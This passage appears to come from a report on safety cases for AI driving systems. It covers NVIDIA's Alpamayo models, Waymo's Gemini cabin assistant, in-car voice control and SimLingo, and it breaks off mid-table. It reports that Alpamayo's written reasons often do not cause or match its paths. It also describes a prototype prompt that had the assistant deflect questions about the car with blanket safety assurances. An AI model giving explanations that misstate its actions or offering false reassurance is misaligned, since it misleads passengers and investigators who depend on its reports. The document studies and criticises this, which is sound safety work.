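A safety case for the officer scene needs evidence that the model reads gestures correctly. Pairs of pictures would test this better than a list of unrelated questions. The officer holds up a palm in one picture and waves the car on in the other, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that guesses randomly between "stop" and "go" scores 25% on average. As with the rare scenes for Dolphins, about 300 varied and independent pairs without an error would support the claim that the failure rate is below 1% for officers and streets like those in the test.

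That result would support a claim about reading gestures in pictures. It wouldn't show that the answer arrives in time, that the driving software uses it, or that the car recovers from a wrong answer. Showing those things requires closed-loop tests. A failure can be more conclusive than a success. If a model gives the same answers when the images are black, even a high score is no evidence that it can see the road.

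DriveBench also tests only language answers. Xie and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to models that output a trajectory, since a model could describe a scene from patterns learned in training and still use the camera image to steer.

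## Alpamayo: a driving model that gives reasons for its path

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action (VLA) models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Before outputting a trajectory, the models write a short reason for it, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. A safety argument for such a model needs evidence that the model drives well. If engineers or investigators rely on the reasons, the argument also needs evidence that the reasons explain the driving. NVIDIA publishes the models' weights, so outside researchers have been able to test both.

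### From camera images to a sentence and a path

NVIDIA's researchers introduced the first of these models, Alpamayo R1, in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). In their experiments, it receives two seconds of video from two front cameras, the car's recent motion and sometimes a route instruction. The vision encoder turns each image into 160 tokens. The language model uses these to write what NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, which names a driving decision and its visible causes.

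A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. It is a generative head, and it refines its random starting numbers x in ten steps:

new x = x + 0.1 × u(x, scene, explanation)

Here u is the correction that the network computes at each step. After the last step, x contains 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. Equations of motion turn these into a trajectory of 64 points covering 6.4 seconds. For example, a car moving at 10 metres per second with an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared slows to 9.8 metres per second after a tenth of a second. Predicting accelerations and curvatures instead of positions makes the path smoother and easier for a real car to follow.

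The explanation is one of the inputs to u, so it can affect the path. But the scene is also an input, and the network could compute the path from the scene alone.

### Training the words and the path to agree

The model learned to write explanations from 700,000 labelled video clips. Labellers chose a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and named causes that were visible in the two seconds before it. They also watched the next six seconds of driving to identify the decision. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so each label is a plausible explanation of what the driver did. For example, a driver who slowed down to look for a parking space might be labelled as slowing for the car in front.

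After this training, the model's path sometimes contradicted its explanation. NVIDIA's researchers reduced the problem with reinforcement learning, using three rewards:

- A large reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference label.
- A rule-based program translated the path into simple manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left. It gave one point if these matched the explanation and none if they didn't.
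- A safety and quality score favoured paths close to the human driver's and penalised collisions and jerky motion.

In the table, path error is the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's.

| Training | Path error | Explanation grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation reward added | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
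| Agreement reward also added | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Safety reward also added | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When training rewarded only the explanations, the grader scored them much higher, but the model's path matched them less often. Evaluating the explanations alone would not have revealed this decline.

The agreement reward compares only manoeuvres, not their causes, so a model that brakes for a red light but writes that it is braking for a cyclist still receives the reward. The grader may catch the mistake, but only if the reference label mentions the light.

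These figures come from a small version with half a billion parameters. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes the released R1, which has 10 billion parameters, as trained by imitation only. Its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, added reinforcement learning. The agreement score of 0.85 therefore can't be assumed to hold for either model.

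### Closed-loop results from R1 to 2 Edge

NVIDIA tests the models in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would see as the car moves. For R1, the researchers chose 75 demanding 20-second scenes. R1 left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version trained on the same clips without explanations. R1 had close encounters with other road users in 3% of scenes, compared with 4% for the other version.

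That is about eight scenes with departures instead of thirteen, and two with close encounters instead of three. The first difference is encouraging, but the second could easily be chance. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test was only partly closed-loop. The researchers excluded events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the rendered images become unreliable there. This is reasonable, but it may leave out some of the worst mistakes.

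NVIDIA announced a much larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, on June 1, 2026. It has 34 billion parameters and takes images from up to seven cameras. Developers can use it outside the car to label clips, evaluate other models or train smaller ones. By August, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* listed it alongside 1 Nano (the current name for R1) and 1.5 Nano.

NVIDIA reports scores of 1.50 ± 0.13 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 on 913 AlpaSim scenes. In the R1 research, this score was the average number of kilometres between road departures or close encounters. The margins overlap, so the results are weak evidence that 2 Super, which is more than three times the size of 1.5, drives better. R1 scored 0.50 on a different set of 75 difficult scenes, so its score isn't comparable.

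Alpamayo 2 Edge followed on November 10. It has just two billion parameters, runs on a computer inside the car and writes explanations only when needed. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation improved its closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without this training. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show how the model compares with others.

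### How far the car travels while the model works

Much of the delay comes from writing the explanation. On a fast workstation graphics card, R1 took 99 milliseconds to get from image to path, and generating 40 tokens of text took 70 of them. The table shows how far a car travels during each delay at 50 kilometres per hour.

| Model and hardware | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| R1 design without an explanation, workstation card | 29 ms | 0.4 m |
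| R1 with an explanation, workstation card | 99 ms | 1.4 m |
| R1 writing its path as tokens too, workstation card | 312 ms | 4.3 m |
| 2 Edge, NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor car computer | 160–190 ms | 2.2–2.6 m |
| Released R1, research software on an A100 chip | 8–15 s | 111–208 m |

The figures for 2 Edge come from the summary of NVIDIA's post. They exceed the 100 milliseconds that the R1 researchers gave as the usual requirement for real-time driving. A delay of 190 milliseconds is still much shorter than the second or so that people commonly take to start braking. The last row describes research software that nobody had tuned for speed, but it shows that publishing a model's weights doesn't make the model ready for use in a car.

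The text can be generated faster. Dinh (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, observes that most tokens in an explanation follow predictably from the car's recent motion, and only a few need fresh visual evidence. Dinh gave the predictable tokens to a faster component, which cut reasoning time to about a quarter of what it had been. Any such method risks treating an unusual scene as routine. With a model such as 2 Edge, delay matters most for safety in the scenes that trigger written reasoning, since those are the scenes that are difficult for it.

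### When a worse image changes the explanation

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested how poor images affect R1. They ran it on 1,996 clips of real driving, first with clean images and then with each of eight disturbances: four strengths of random pixel noise, a darkened image, a brightened image, and light and heavy artificial fog. This gave 15,968 pairs of clean and disturbed runs. R1's explanation differed by at least one word in 34% of the pairs.

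They measured how far the path moved by combining the shifts of all 64 points:

d = √(|p₁ − q₁|² + |p₂ − q₂|² + … + |p₆₄ − q₆₄|²)

where p is a point on the clean path and q the matching point on the disturbed one. The average d was 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed, which is 5.3 times as far. This doesn't mean that the car would be 21.8 metres off course. If every point moves by one metre, d is eight metres, so the two averages correspond to typical shifts of about 0.5 and 2.7 metres.

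A changed explanation is good evidence that the model is planning a different path, but much weaker evidence that the new path is dangerous. Under the strongest noise, more than half of the explanations changed, yet the average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations and increased the average distance by 0.05 metres.

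*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, June 2026), a follow-up, examined whether a bigger change in the text goes with a bigger change in the path. It measured word overlap as the number of words the two explanations share divided by the number that occur in either. Among the pairs with changed explanations, the correlation between this overlap and d was −0.027, which is close to zero. On average, small edits came with about as large a shift as complete rewrites. But word overlap ignores meaning, and replacing "stop" with "go" changes only one word, so the result doesn't rule out that a bigger change in meaning moves the path further.

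Part of the 5.3-fold difference may also come from random number generation. Both runs in a pair began with the same random seed, so if the text stays the same, the action expert probably starts from the same random numbers in both runs. A text of a different length could use up more or fewer random numbers and make the expert start from different ones, which might change the path by itself. Running the same clean clip with several seeds would show how large this effect is.

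A changed explanation could serve as an alarm. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested how well it detected cases where d was above five metres. The alarm went off in 65% of these cases and in 10% of the others. But it needs a clean copy of the image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but haven't tested this. R1's explanations gave no warning on their own, since they described the lane ahead as clear just as confidently with corrupted images as with clean ones.

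### Noise limits and six bands of error

The follow-up study sorts the clips by driving situation and gives each situation a noise limit, which is the strongest tested noise at which the average path error stays within 15% of its value on clean images. Noise strength, σ, is the typical random change in a pixel's brightness, and the study tested values of 10, 30, 50 and 70.

To measure severity, Priyadershi and Frtunikj used six overlapping bell curves to describe the spread of d among the pairs with changed explanations. The third column below divides d by eight to give the typical shift of a single point.

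| Band | Average d | Typical shift per point | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 m | 0.7 m | 35% |
| 2 | 16.0 m | 2.0 m | 31% |
| 3 | 29.4 m | 3.7 m | 17% |
| 4 | 47.2 m | 5.9 m | 11% |
| 5 | 76.0 m | 9.5 m | 4% |
| 6 | 124.2 m | 15.5 m | 1% |

Six bell curves fitted better than five, but a smooth distribution with a long tail can also need several bell curves to fit it. The bands are a convenient summary. They don't prove that the model fails in six distinct ways, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't claim that they do.

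| Situation | Clips | Error on clean images | Noise limit (σ) | Changed pairs in bands 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersections | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 13.6% |

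Stop signals tolerate more noise than lane keeping but have about four times the share of severe changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute the tolerance to a traffic light standing out even in a noisy picture, while staying in lane depends on finer detail. The changes are more often severe because wrongly pulling away puts the car much farther off than a lane error does. A car that misjudges its lane by a metre at every point has a d of eight metres. A car that pulls away gently from a red light, at 1.5 metres per second squared, has travelled 31 metres after 6.4 seconds, and its d is about 112 metres.

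The difference in severity is better supported than the difference in tolerance. The 15% rule allows the error to grow by 0.37 metres at stop signals but by only 0.20 metres in lane keeping, because the clean error is larger at stop signals. *Lost in Fog* reports increases of up to 0.36 metres at stop signals, just under what the rule allows. A limit set in metres instead of as a percentage might have reversed the order of the two situations. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled the clips, the tolerance limit for stop signals came out at 70 only 56% of the time, and the plausible range for lane keeping ran from 10 to 70.

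Both studies use synthetic disturbances, whereas dirt on a real lens stays in the same place from frame to frame. The studies are open-loop and contain no collision data, so "severe" means a large change in the path, not a predicted collision. Both authors work for NVIDIA, although the results are unfavorable to its model. They propose listing a noise limit and a severity rate for every situation in the ODD under SOTIF, the standard for harm that occurs when nothing is broken. That seems sensible, since a single average would hide the results for stop signals.

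### Does the stated reason cause the action?

The noise studies show a correlation between explanations and paths. The model produces both from the image, so adding noise to the image could change them together even if the path didn't depend on the explanation. To test for dependence, researchers have to keep the images fixed and change the explanations.

Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models, including R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced the model's explanation with an altered one and let it compute a new path. Any rewording might disturb the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

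effect = (shift caused by the altered text) − (shift caused by a paraphrase)

The shifts are averages over all points on the path. For scale, the last row gives the shift when the cameras go black.

| Change | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision, for example right to left | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
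| Delete the explanation | 0.22 m | 0.005 m |
| Black out the cameras | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of the text. The three altered decisions moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blacking out the cameras did, and the rewritten decision moved the end of the path by about two metres. But deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The model therefore usually produces the same path without any explanation, although a false one can change it. This is awkward for a safety argument, because the explanations can do harm and seem to add little even when they are correct.

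R1 depends more on having some text. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj stopped it from writing an explanation, and its path error on clean images rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. Removing the explanation also increased the error under every disturbance, most clearly in lane changes. This is evidence that writing helps R1, but the model had learned to plan after writing, so removing the text also put it in an unfamiliar situation. Inserting meaningless text of the same length is a better control. When Manalu and colleagues did that, R1's path moved only 0.03 metres more than with a paraphrase, which suggests that much of the effect of deletion comes from the missing tokens rather than the missing reasons.

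Other tests also suggest a weak link between the model's explanations and its path. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations for one scene, and its path didn't change. A single scene shows only that this can happen. They also asked 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affect the car's behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while a general model with the same language backbone reached 70.6%. Some of the shortfall may be due to formatting, because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with path error.

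*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reached a similar result by training models with and without particular inputs. Their planning scores barely fell without the written reasoning, but fell sharply without the navigation instructions and data on the car's own motion.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited explanation describes the path. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes. R1's did so in 59 of 121. Both rates are close to chance. This test probably makes the models look worse than they are, because many of Alpamayo's sideways moves are small nudges around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its line. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right can still finish to the left of where it was heading. AutoVLA, another of the models, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but its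 left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which is consistent with many of them being turns. It would be fairer to check the direction of the first steering movement relative to the lane.

The explanations did change with the images. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer treated the object as present, although the new path didn't always follow the manoeuvre they described. The explanations are therefore quite good evidence of what the model detected, but poor evidence of why it steered as it did. NVIDIA passes them to Halos, its safety validation programme, to show how the model understands a scene. An investigator who finds "stopping for the officer" in a crash log would still need to test whether the car would have stopped without the officer.

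### Rare scenes and a small model without language

Explanations are supposed to help most in rare situations, and R1's results partly support this. On ordinary clips, a small version with explanations came within 0.794 metres of the human path, compared with 0.834 metres for the version without. On a set of challenging clips, the distances were 0.868 and 0.994 metres, an improvement of about an eighth. However, these figures count only whichever of six paths was closest to the human's, whereas a car has to choose one path without knowing what a human would do.

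Distance from a human path is also a questionable standard in a rare scene, where several responses may be good. If a driver passed a fallen ladder on the left, a model that stops safely behind it gets a poor score. Waymo's end-to-end dataset of long-tail scenes addresses this with human ratings of several possible paths, and a model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. *Alpamayo-R1* cites the winner of Waymo's 2025 challenge, a VLA named Poutine that writes out its reasoning, to show that such models excel in the long tail. The win shows that Poutine was the best entry overall, but not that its reasoning was responsible. The test is also still open-loop, even with human ratings.

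In November 2026, researchers at KE:SAI released a driving model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of R1's size, and no language component. It uses the current image from the front camera and one from a second earlier. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the model scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 after less than a day of training on eight chips. With the same weights, it also did well on five other driving tests.

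KE:SAI's explanation is that a model given its current speed can learn to predict most recorded driving by keeping that speed, a shortcut that makes it brake too late when the car ahead slows down. The researchers therefore trained the model's vision first, then gave it its speed, and added points along the route last. About seven of the model's 1,800 hours of training data came from AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have given it an advantage in that simulator.

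The result is strong evidence that a model doesn't need language to do well in AlpaSim, but much weaker evidence about the long tail. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives, and its 913 scenes of 20 seconds each contain about five hours of driving. Even if NVIDIA picked the most difficult scenes, a set that small can include only a few kinds of rare event, with perhaps one or two examples of each. The score counts road departures and close encounters, so a car that ignores an officer's signal loses nothing unless it also comes too close to someone. General knowledge about officers would therefore hardly affect the score.

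Even so, the small model makes it harder to argue from existing results that language helps. Alpamayo's developers would need to show an advantage in scenes where that knowledge matters, such as an officer overruling a light, a rolling roadblock or a loading school bus, with other road users who react. Running each scene with the explanation intact, deleted and replaced by a false one would separate the effect of the words from the effect of a larger network. Alpamayo 2 Edge suits this test because it already determines when to generate an explanation. Its developers could compare its driving with and without explanations, and count the rare scenes in which it generated no explanation.

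## Gemini in Waymo: an assistant kept apart from the driving

Alpamayo uses one model to write reasons and plan a path. In contrast, the assistant in Waymo's Ojai robotaxi, a four-seat minivan described in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026), has almost no connection to the driving. Passengers press an icon on a screen to talk to the assistant, Google's Gemini.

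According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the assistant can adjust the cabin, give information about the trip and answer general questions, such as where to find coffee nearby. It can also pass on a passenger's request to pull over. It has no other control over the car's movement or route, and no access to real-time driving data. Waymo still called it a beta in July. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* that it was available to all Ojai riders by late August. The Gemini-trained VLM in Waymo's driving system is a separate component.

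### How separation shrinks the safety argument

If a model can influence a car's path, the safety case has to cover every combination of conversation and traffic. When the assistant is kept apart from the driving, as Gemini is in Waymo's cars, much of the safety case can instead focus on a short list of commands the car accepts from it.

In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant*, Wong published the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a language model before any conversation starts, for an early version of the assistant found in Waymo's app. The prompt gave the assistant only 12 functions, which covered the cabin lights, music, temperature, fan, current location and calls to Support, Waymo's staff for passengers. None of them moved the car. The prototype directed passengers who wanted to stop to a button on the screen. The released version differs on this point, and its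 other rules may have changed too.

Engineers can test such an interface by replacing Gemini with a program that sends every permitted command, including pull-over requests, at the worst possible moments. If the car still drives safely, Gemini can't make it drive dangerously through those commands. The result holds even when Google updates the model, as long as the interface and the driving software stay the same.

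The argument also has to cover anything else the two systems share. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini as working "entirely independently" of the driving system. Engineers could check this by overloading or crashing the assistant during a drive and measuring whether the driving software slows down. They should also check that a conversation with Gemini can't block a call from Support. *Waymo网约车Ojai搭载Gemini对话助手* (钟, 2026) points out that Waymo hasn't disclosed which parts of the assistant run in the car and which in the cloud, or how quickly it responds.

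### What can still go wrong

The remaining hazards come mostly from what passengers do after hearing an answer. The table gives a short hazard analysis, with safeguards Waymo could use and ways to measure whether they work.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Safeguard | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mishears or ignores an emergency | Help arrives too late | Connect the passenger to Support whenever there is doubt | Share of staged emergencies in which a person answers within 30 seconds |
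| It requests a pull-over at a bad moment | The car stops in a dangerous place | The driving software chooses when and where to stop | Collisions, hard braking and unsafe stops in closed-loop tests with badly timed requests |
| It gives false reassurance | The passenger doesn't seek help or report a fault | Admit that it has no driving data, and offer Support | How soon people seek help during a simulated dangerous ride, with and without the assistant |
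| It gives wrong advice about leaving the car | The passenger steps into traffic or stays in a burning car | Fixed answers for known situations, and Support for the rest | Dangerous answers to the same question asked in different situations |

**Emergencies.** The prototype was instructed to direct passengers to the Support button or 911 rather than provide emergency help. This is a weak safeguard for someone who is confused or can't reach the screen. The prototype already had a function for calling Support, so a better design would have the assistant place the call. Recognising the word "stroke" is of little use unless a person answers that call, so the test should measure whether someone does.

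Suppose Waymo wants 95% confidence that the assistant mishandles fewer than 1% of spoken emergency requests. About 300 staged requests without a failure would be enough. But if the true failure rate is 0.2%, the chance of getting through all 300 is only

0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so a good assistant would fail the test almost half the time. Allowing up to three failures makes the test fairer, but it needs more requests. For three failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 7.75/n, which gives

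n = 7.75 / 0.01 = 775

An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass this test about 93% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% would pass only about 5% of the time.

Real emergencies are too rare to provide 775 examples. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports 99 calls about unresponsive passengers during Waymo's first nine months in Austin, and 250 in San Francisco in 2025. About 3% of the Austin calls led to a hospital trip. If that share holds in San Francisco, the two cities would have about 11 hospital trips a year, and collecting 775 would take nearly 70 years. An unresponsive passenger also can't press the Gemini icon, so the assistant can't replace Waymo's checks through cabin cameras and speakers.

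The staged requests would need to cover many speakers, accents and languages, and include background noise, slurred speech and indirect phrases such as "I feel strange". If only ten actors recorded the 775 requests, the evidence would be much weaker, because the assistant might fail on one actor's accent every time.

False alarms matter too, but they do fairly little harm if they go to Support instead of 911. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. If every car had the assistant, one passenger in ten used it and one conversation in 1,000 caused a false alarm, Support would get 50 extra calls a week, which seems reasonable if it means missing fewer emergencies.

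A misheard request to pull over is mostly a nuisance if the driving software picks a safe place to stop. The prototype's instructions describe an on-screen button that asks the passenger to confirm and lets them cancel afterwards. For a spoken request, letting the passenger cancel is probably better than waiting for confirmation, since a sick passenger may not respond when asked to confirm.

Sometimes a passenger needs the car to move. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Sherman Watson sat in a stopped Waymo for about ten minutes while two people attacked it and shattered the windshield. Watson couldn't get Support to move the car. An assistant that can request only a pull-over could have helped only by reaching a person faster.

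In May 2026, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that drove through cones into a freeway construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo", according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). The Gemini prototype was scripted to assure nervous passengers that the driving system sees all around the car and is designed to keep a safe distance. That assurance would have dangerously misled someone in Slade's position, even if it accurately described the design.

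**Leaving the car.** Waymo advises passengers to stay belted in and contact Support if the car has pulled over or stopped in the road for safety. Waymo's *What to do after a collision* warns that the car may also drive on to a safer place after a crash. But when asked how to unlock the door to leave, the prototype said to pull the handle once to unlock the door and again to open it. This is the right answer at the destination or in a fire, but a bad one at a red light with traffic on both sides.

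The prototype's rules for requests such as "Can I get out now?" depended on whether the car was moving, waiting at a light or at its destination. If the released assistant doesn't receive even that information, it can't apply such rules. Asking it the same question at a kerb, at a red light and in a smoke-filled cabin would expose the problem.

### Why did the car stop?

Without driving data, Gemini also can't truthfully explain why the car has stopped. During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymos stopped to wait for a reply from remote staff. "Probably a traffic light" would be the right answer for most stops in ordinary traffic, but it would have been wrong for these stops, when passengers had the most reason to ask. An honest assistant would say that it doesn't know and offer to call Support.

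The prototype's instructions went further by requiring the assistant never to "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" the car's real-time actions, and to change the subject to Waymo's general commitment to safety. The ban on speculation is sensible, but the statement about safety is harder to defend because the assistant would make it whether or not the car was driving well.

Waymo could give the assistant more information without giving it more control. The driving software could send a few fixed messages, such as "waiting for remote assistance" or "stopped for an emergency vehicle", and the assistant could read them aloud. The argument about commands would still hold as long as the assistant could send only pull-over requests to the driving software. Waymo would then need evidence that the messages were accurate. The tests of Alpamayo's explanations showed that such evidence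 is difficult to get when a neural network chooses the path.

The accuracy of an assistant's explanations matters because they change how much people trust the car. *When2Talk* (2026) cites research finding that explaining why a car acts can increase trust more than describing the action alone, and that speech can increase it further. It also cites evidence that communicating uncertainty helps people judge what the car can do.

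*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tested how wrong explanations affected 232 people in a simulated driving study. Errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. Participants also rated the car's driving ability lower, although the driving was identical, so they treated the explanations as evidence about the driving. Gemini is separate from the driving system, so neither a silly answer nor a fluent one shows how well the car drives.

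More accurate explanations can also make passengers less calm. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), 39 people rode in a driving simulator and heard either specific or vague explanations. Specific explanations that revealed mistakes in the car's perception made them more anxious. If a company tested its assistant only by asking passengers how calm they felt, it might favour vague answers that hide faults. A better test would show people both good and bad driving and check whether their trust falls when the driving gets worse, because an assistant that keeps trust equally high in both cases is causing overtrust.

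### When the person in the car has to watch the road

Assistants in ordinary cars pose an added hazard because the person talking to them may be driving. On February 25, 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 in China told the car to turn off its reading lights. The voice system also turned off the headlights, and the car hit a highway guardrail after attempts to turn them back on failed, according to Global Times. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports no injuries and describes a similar fault in the Zeekr 001, where the command "Turn off all lights" could also affect exterior lights.

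Lynk & Co changed the software so that drivers can turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. This is a stronger fix than better speech recognition because it works even when the system misunderstands the driver. The crash also shows why the short list of commands needs its own hazard analysis, since a voice system that can turn off the headlights can cause a crash without controlling the steering.

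Some systems do let drivers direct the car by voice. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, introduced a VLA in 2025 that accepts spoken instructions, such as changing speed. Tesla has been working toward voice control with Grok, the chatbot it put in its cars in 2025. Grok at first handled questions and news, and later could also add stops and change the navigation route, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026). In June 2026, Elon Musk estimated that voice control of Tesla's supervised self-driving software would arrive in about three months, IT之家's *马斯克：Grok语音控制特斯拉FSD功能将在3个月左右推出* (2026) reports. A driver could then tell the car to turn left at the next stop sign or reverse into a particular parking space.

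Assuring the safety of such a system requires evidence that it interprets instructions correctly and refuses dangerous ones. Tesla's supervised software also relies on the driver to catch mistakes, so it matters whether talking to the assistant makes the driver less attentive.

*Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) measured this on public roads in Maryland. The researchers, from Google and the consulting firm Exponent, recruited 32 drivers to reach a target of 24. While driving, participants wore a device that vibrated against the collarbone every three to five seconds and had to press a switch each time. A response later than 2.5 seconds counted as a miss.

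| Task while driving | Missed signals | Average glance at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following a route on the screen | 28.7% | 0.58 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s |
| One question to Gemini | 44.5% | 0.70 s |
| Conversation with Gemini | 43.0% | 0.63 s |
| Difficult memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s |

Drivers missed about 50% more signals when they talked to Gemini than when they only followed the route. Longer conversations didn't increase the miss rate further. Drivers' glances away from the road averaged well below the two-second limit in US guidelines. But when they asked single questions, they looked back at the road for an average of only 3.9 seconds between glances, less than the six seconds Monk and colleagues cite as enough to rebuild awareness of the traffic.

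They conclude that the results support safe deployment, mainly because Gemini was about as demanding as a hands-free call, and large studies of everyday driving haven't linked such calls to more crashes. This is a reasonable argument for manual driving, but the comparison isn't very precise. For single questions, the difference from a phone call was 1.4 percentage points, and the reported statistics imply a margin of about six points either way. The study also measured missed vibrations rather than missed hazards such as pedestrians, and the route avoided highways and heavy traffic.

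The argument is weaker for a car that steers itself under supervision. Monk and colleagues suggest that drivers may compensate for a conversation by slowing down or leaving a larger gap, but here the software controls speed and following distance. The driver's remaining task is to notice the software's mistakes, which is closer to what the vibration test measures. In a direct test, people would supervise an automated car on a closed track and ask it to turn, and the car would begin the wrong turn. Researchers could compare how quickly people brake after giving the instruction by voice, after using the indicator, and in the middle of an unrelated conversation.

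## SimLingo: a safety case for a car that takes instructions in words

A car that takes driving instructions from passengers has to follow the safe ones and refuse the dangerous ones. SimLingo is a research VLA whose developers trained it to do both. They trained and tested it only in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Other researchers have since drafted a safety case for it.

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds its driving model from a small general VLM with about a billion parameters. The model receives an image from one front camera, the car's speed, a route and a text prompt. It first writes a short comment on what the car should do and why, then outputs two sets of points. One set gives the car's position every quarter of a second, which determines the speed, and the other gives its path metre by metre, which determines the steering.

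### Training the model to use the words

If a recorded car brakes at a red light and developers later add the instruction "slow down", a model can learn to brake from the light alone and ignore the words. Renz and colleagues avoided this with a method they call Action Dreaming. For a single recorded moment, their software computes several possible futures, in which the car speeds up, slows down, reaches a given speed, changes lanes or drives towards an object such as a traffic cone. The same image then appears in training with several instructions and several paths, so the model must use the words to find the right path.

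Some of these paths end in a crash. The software labels each path as safe or unsafe and adds a reason if the car shouldn't follow it. A switch in the prompt determines whether the model should follow or reject an unsafe instruction. When the switch is on, the model outputs the requested path, however dangerous, but no car carries it out. When it is off, the model has to reject the instruction. Renz and colleagues trained the model on both settings equally often.

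### Scores for driving, following and refusing

In closed-loop tests on 220 short CARLA routes, SimLingo completed 67.3% without an infraction. The rate was 57.0% on routes that required overtaking. A smaller version without language did about as well overall, so adding language didn't noticeably harm the driving.

SimLingo followed 73.0% of instructions in the Action Dreaming test, compared with about 25% for a version trained only on CARLA's own navigation commands. But the test was open-loop and was run with the switch on. Some of the instructions told the car to drive into things, so the score includes obedience that would be dangerous on a road. Renz and colleagues don't report a success rate for refusing instructions.

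*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well SimLingo follows instructions in closed loop. SimLingo started twice from the same scene with conflicting requests, such as turning left and going straight, and each request was repeated in three wordings. It fully completed 30 of 384 requests (7.8%), and both requests in only 2 of 192 pairs. Many of the tasks, such as parking in a numbered space, were much harder than those in its training, but it fully completed only 13.5% of requests even for single manoeuvres.

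The criteria were also strict. When looser criteria gave credit for roughly the right manoeuvre, SimLingo succeeded at 48.7% of requests and 35.9% of pairs. The instructions therefore affect its driving, but it seldom finishes the task safely and completely. In one scene it completed "Turn left at this intersection", but failed the safety check with two other wordings of the same request.

You et al. also tested six requests that a car shouldn't carry out as worded, including an unsafe overtake, tailgating and parking in an occupied space. SimLingo didn't carry out any of them as asked, but it didn't handle any of them safely either. LMDrive, an older model, stayed safe in five. Six cases are too few to give a precise failure rate, since a model that fails 61% of the time would still fail all six about once in 20 tries. But they do show that disobeying a dangerous request isn't enough to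 keep the car safe.

### How RAISE builds the argument

Yu and colleagues built the safety case for SimLingo with RAISE, a method they published in March 2026. The safety case starts with a hazard analysis that combines five functions of the system with nine driving situations.

| Functions | Situations |
|---|---|
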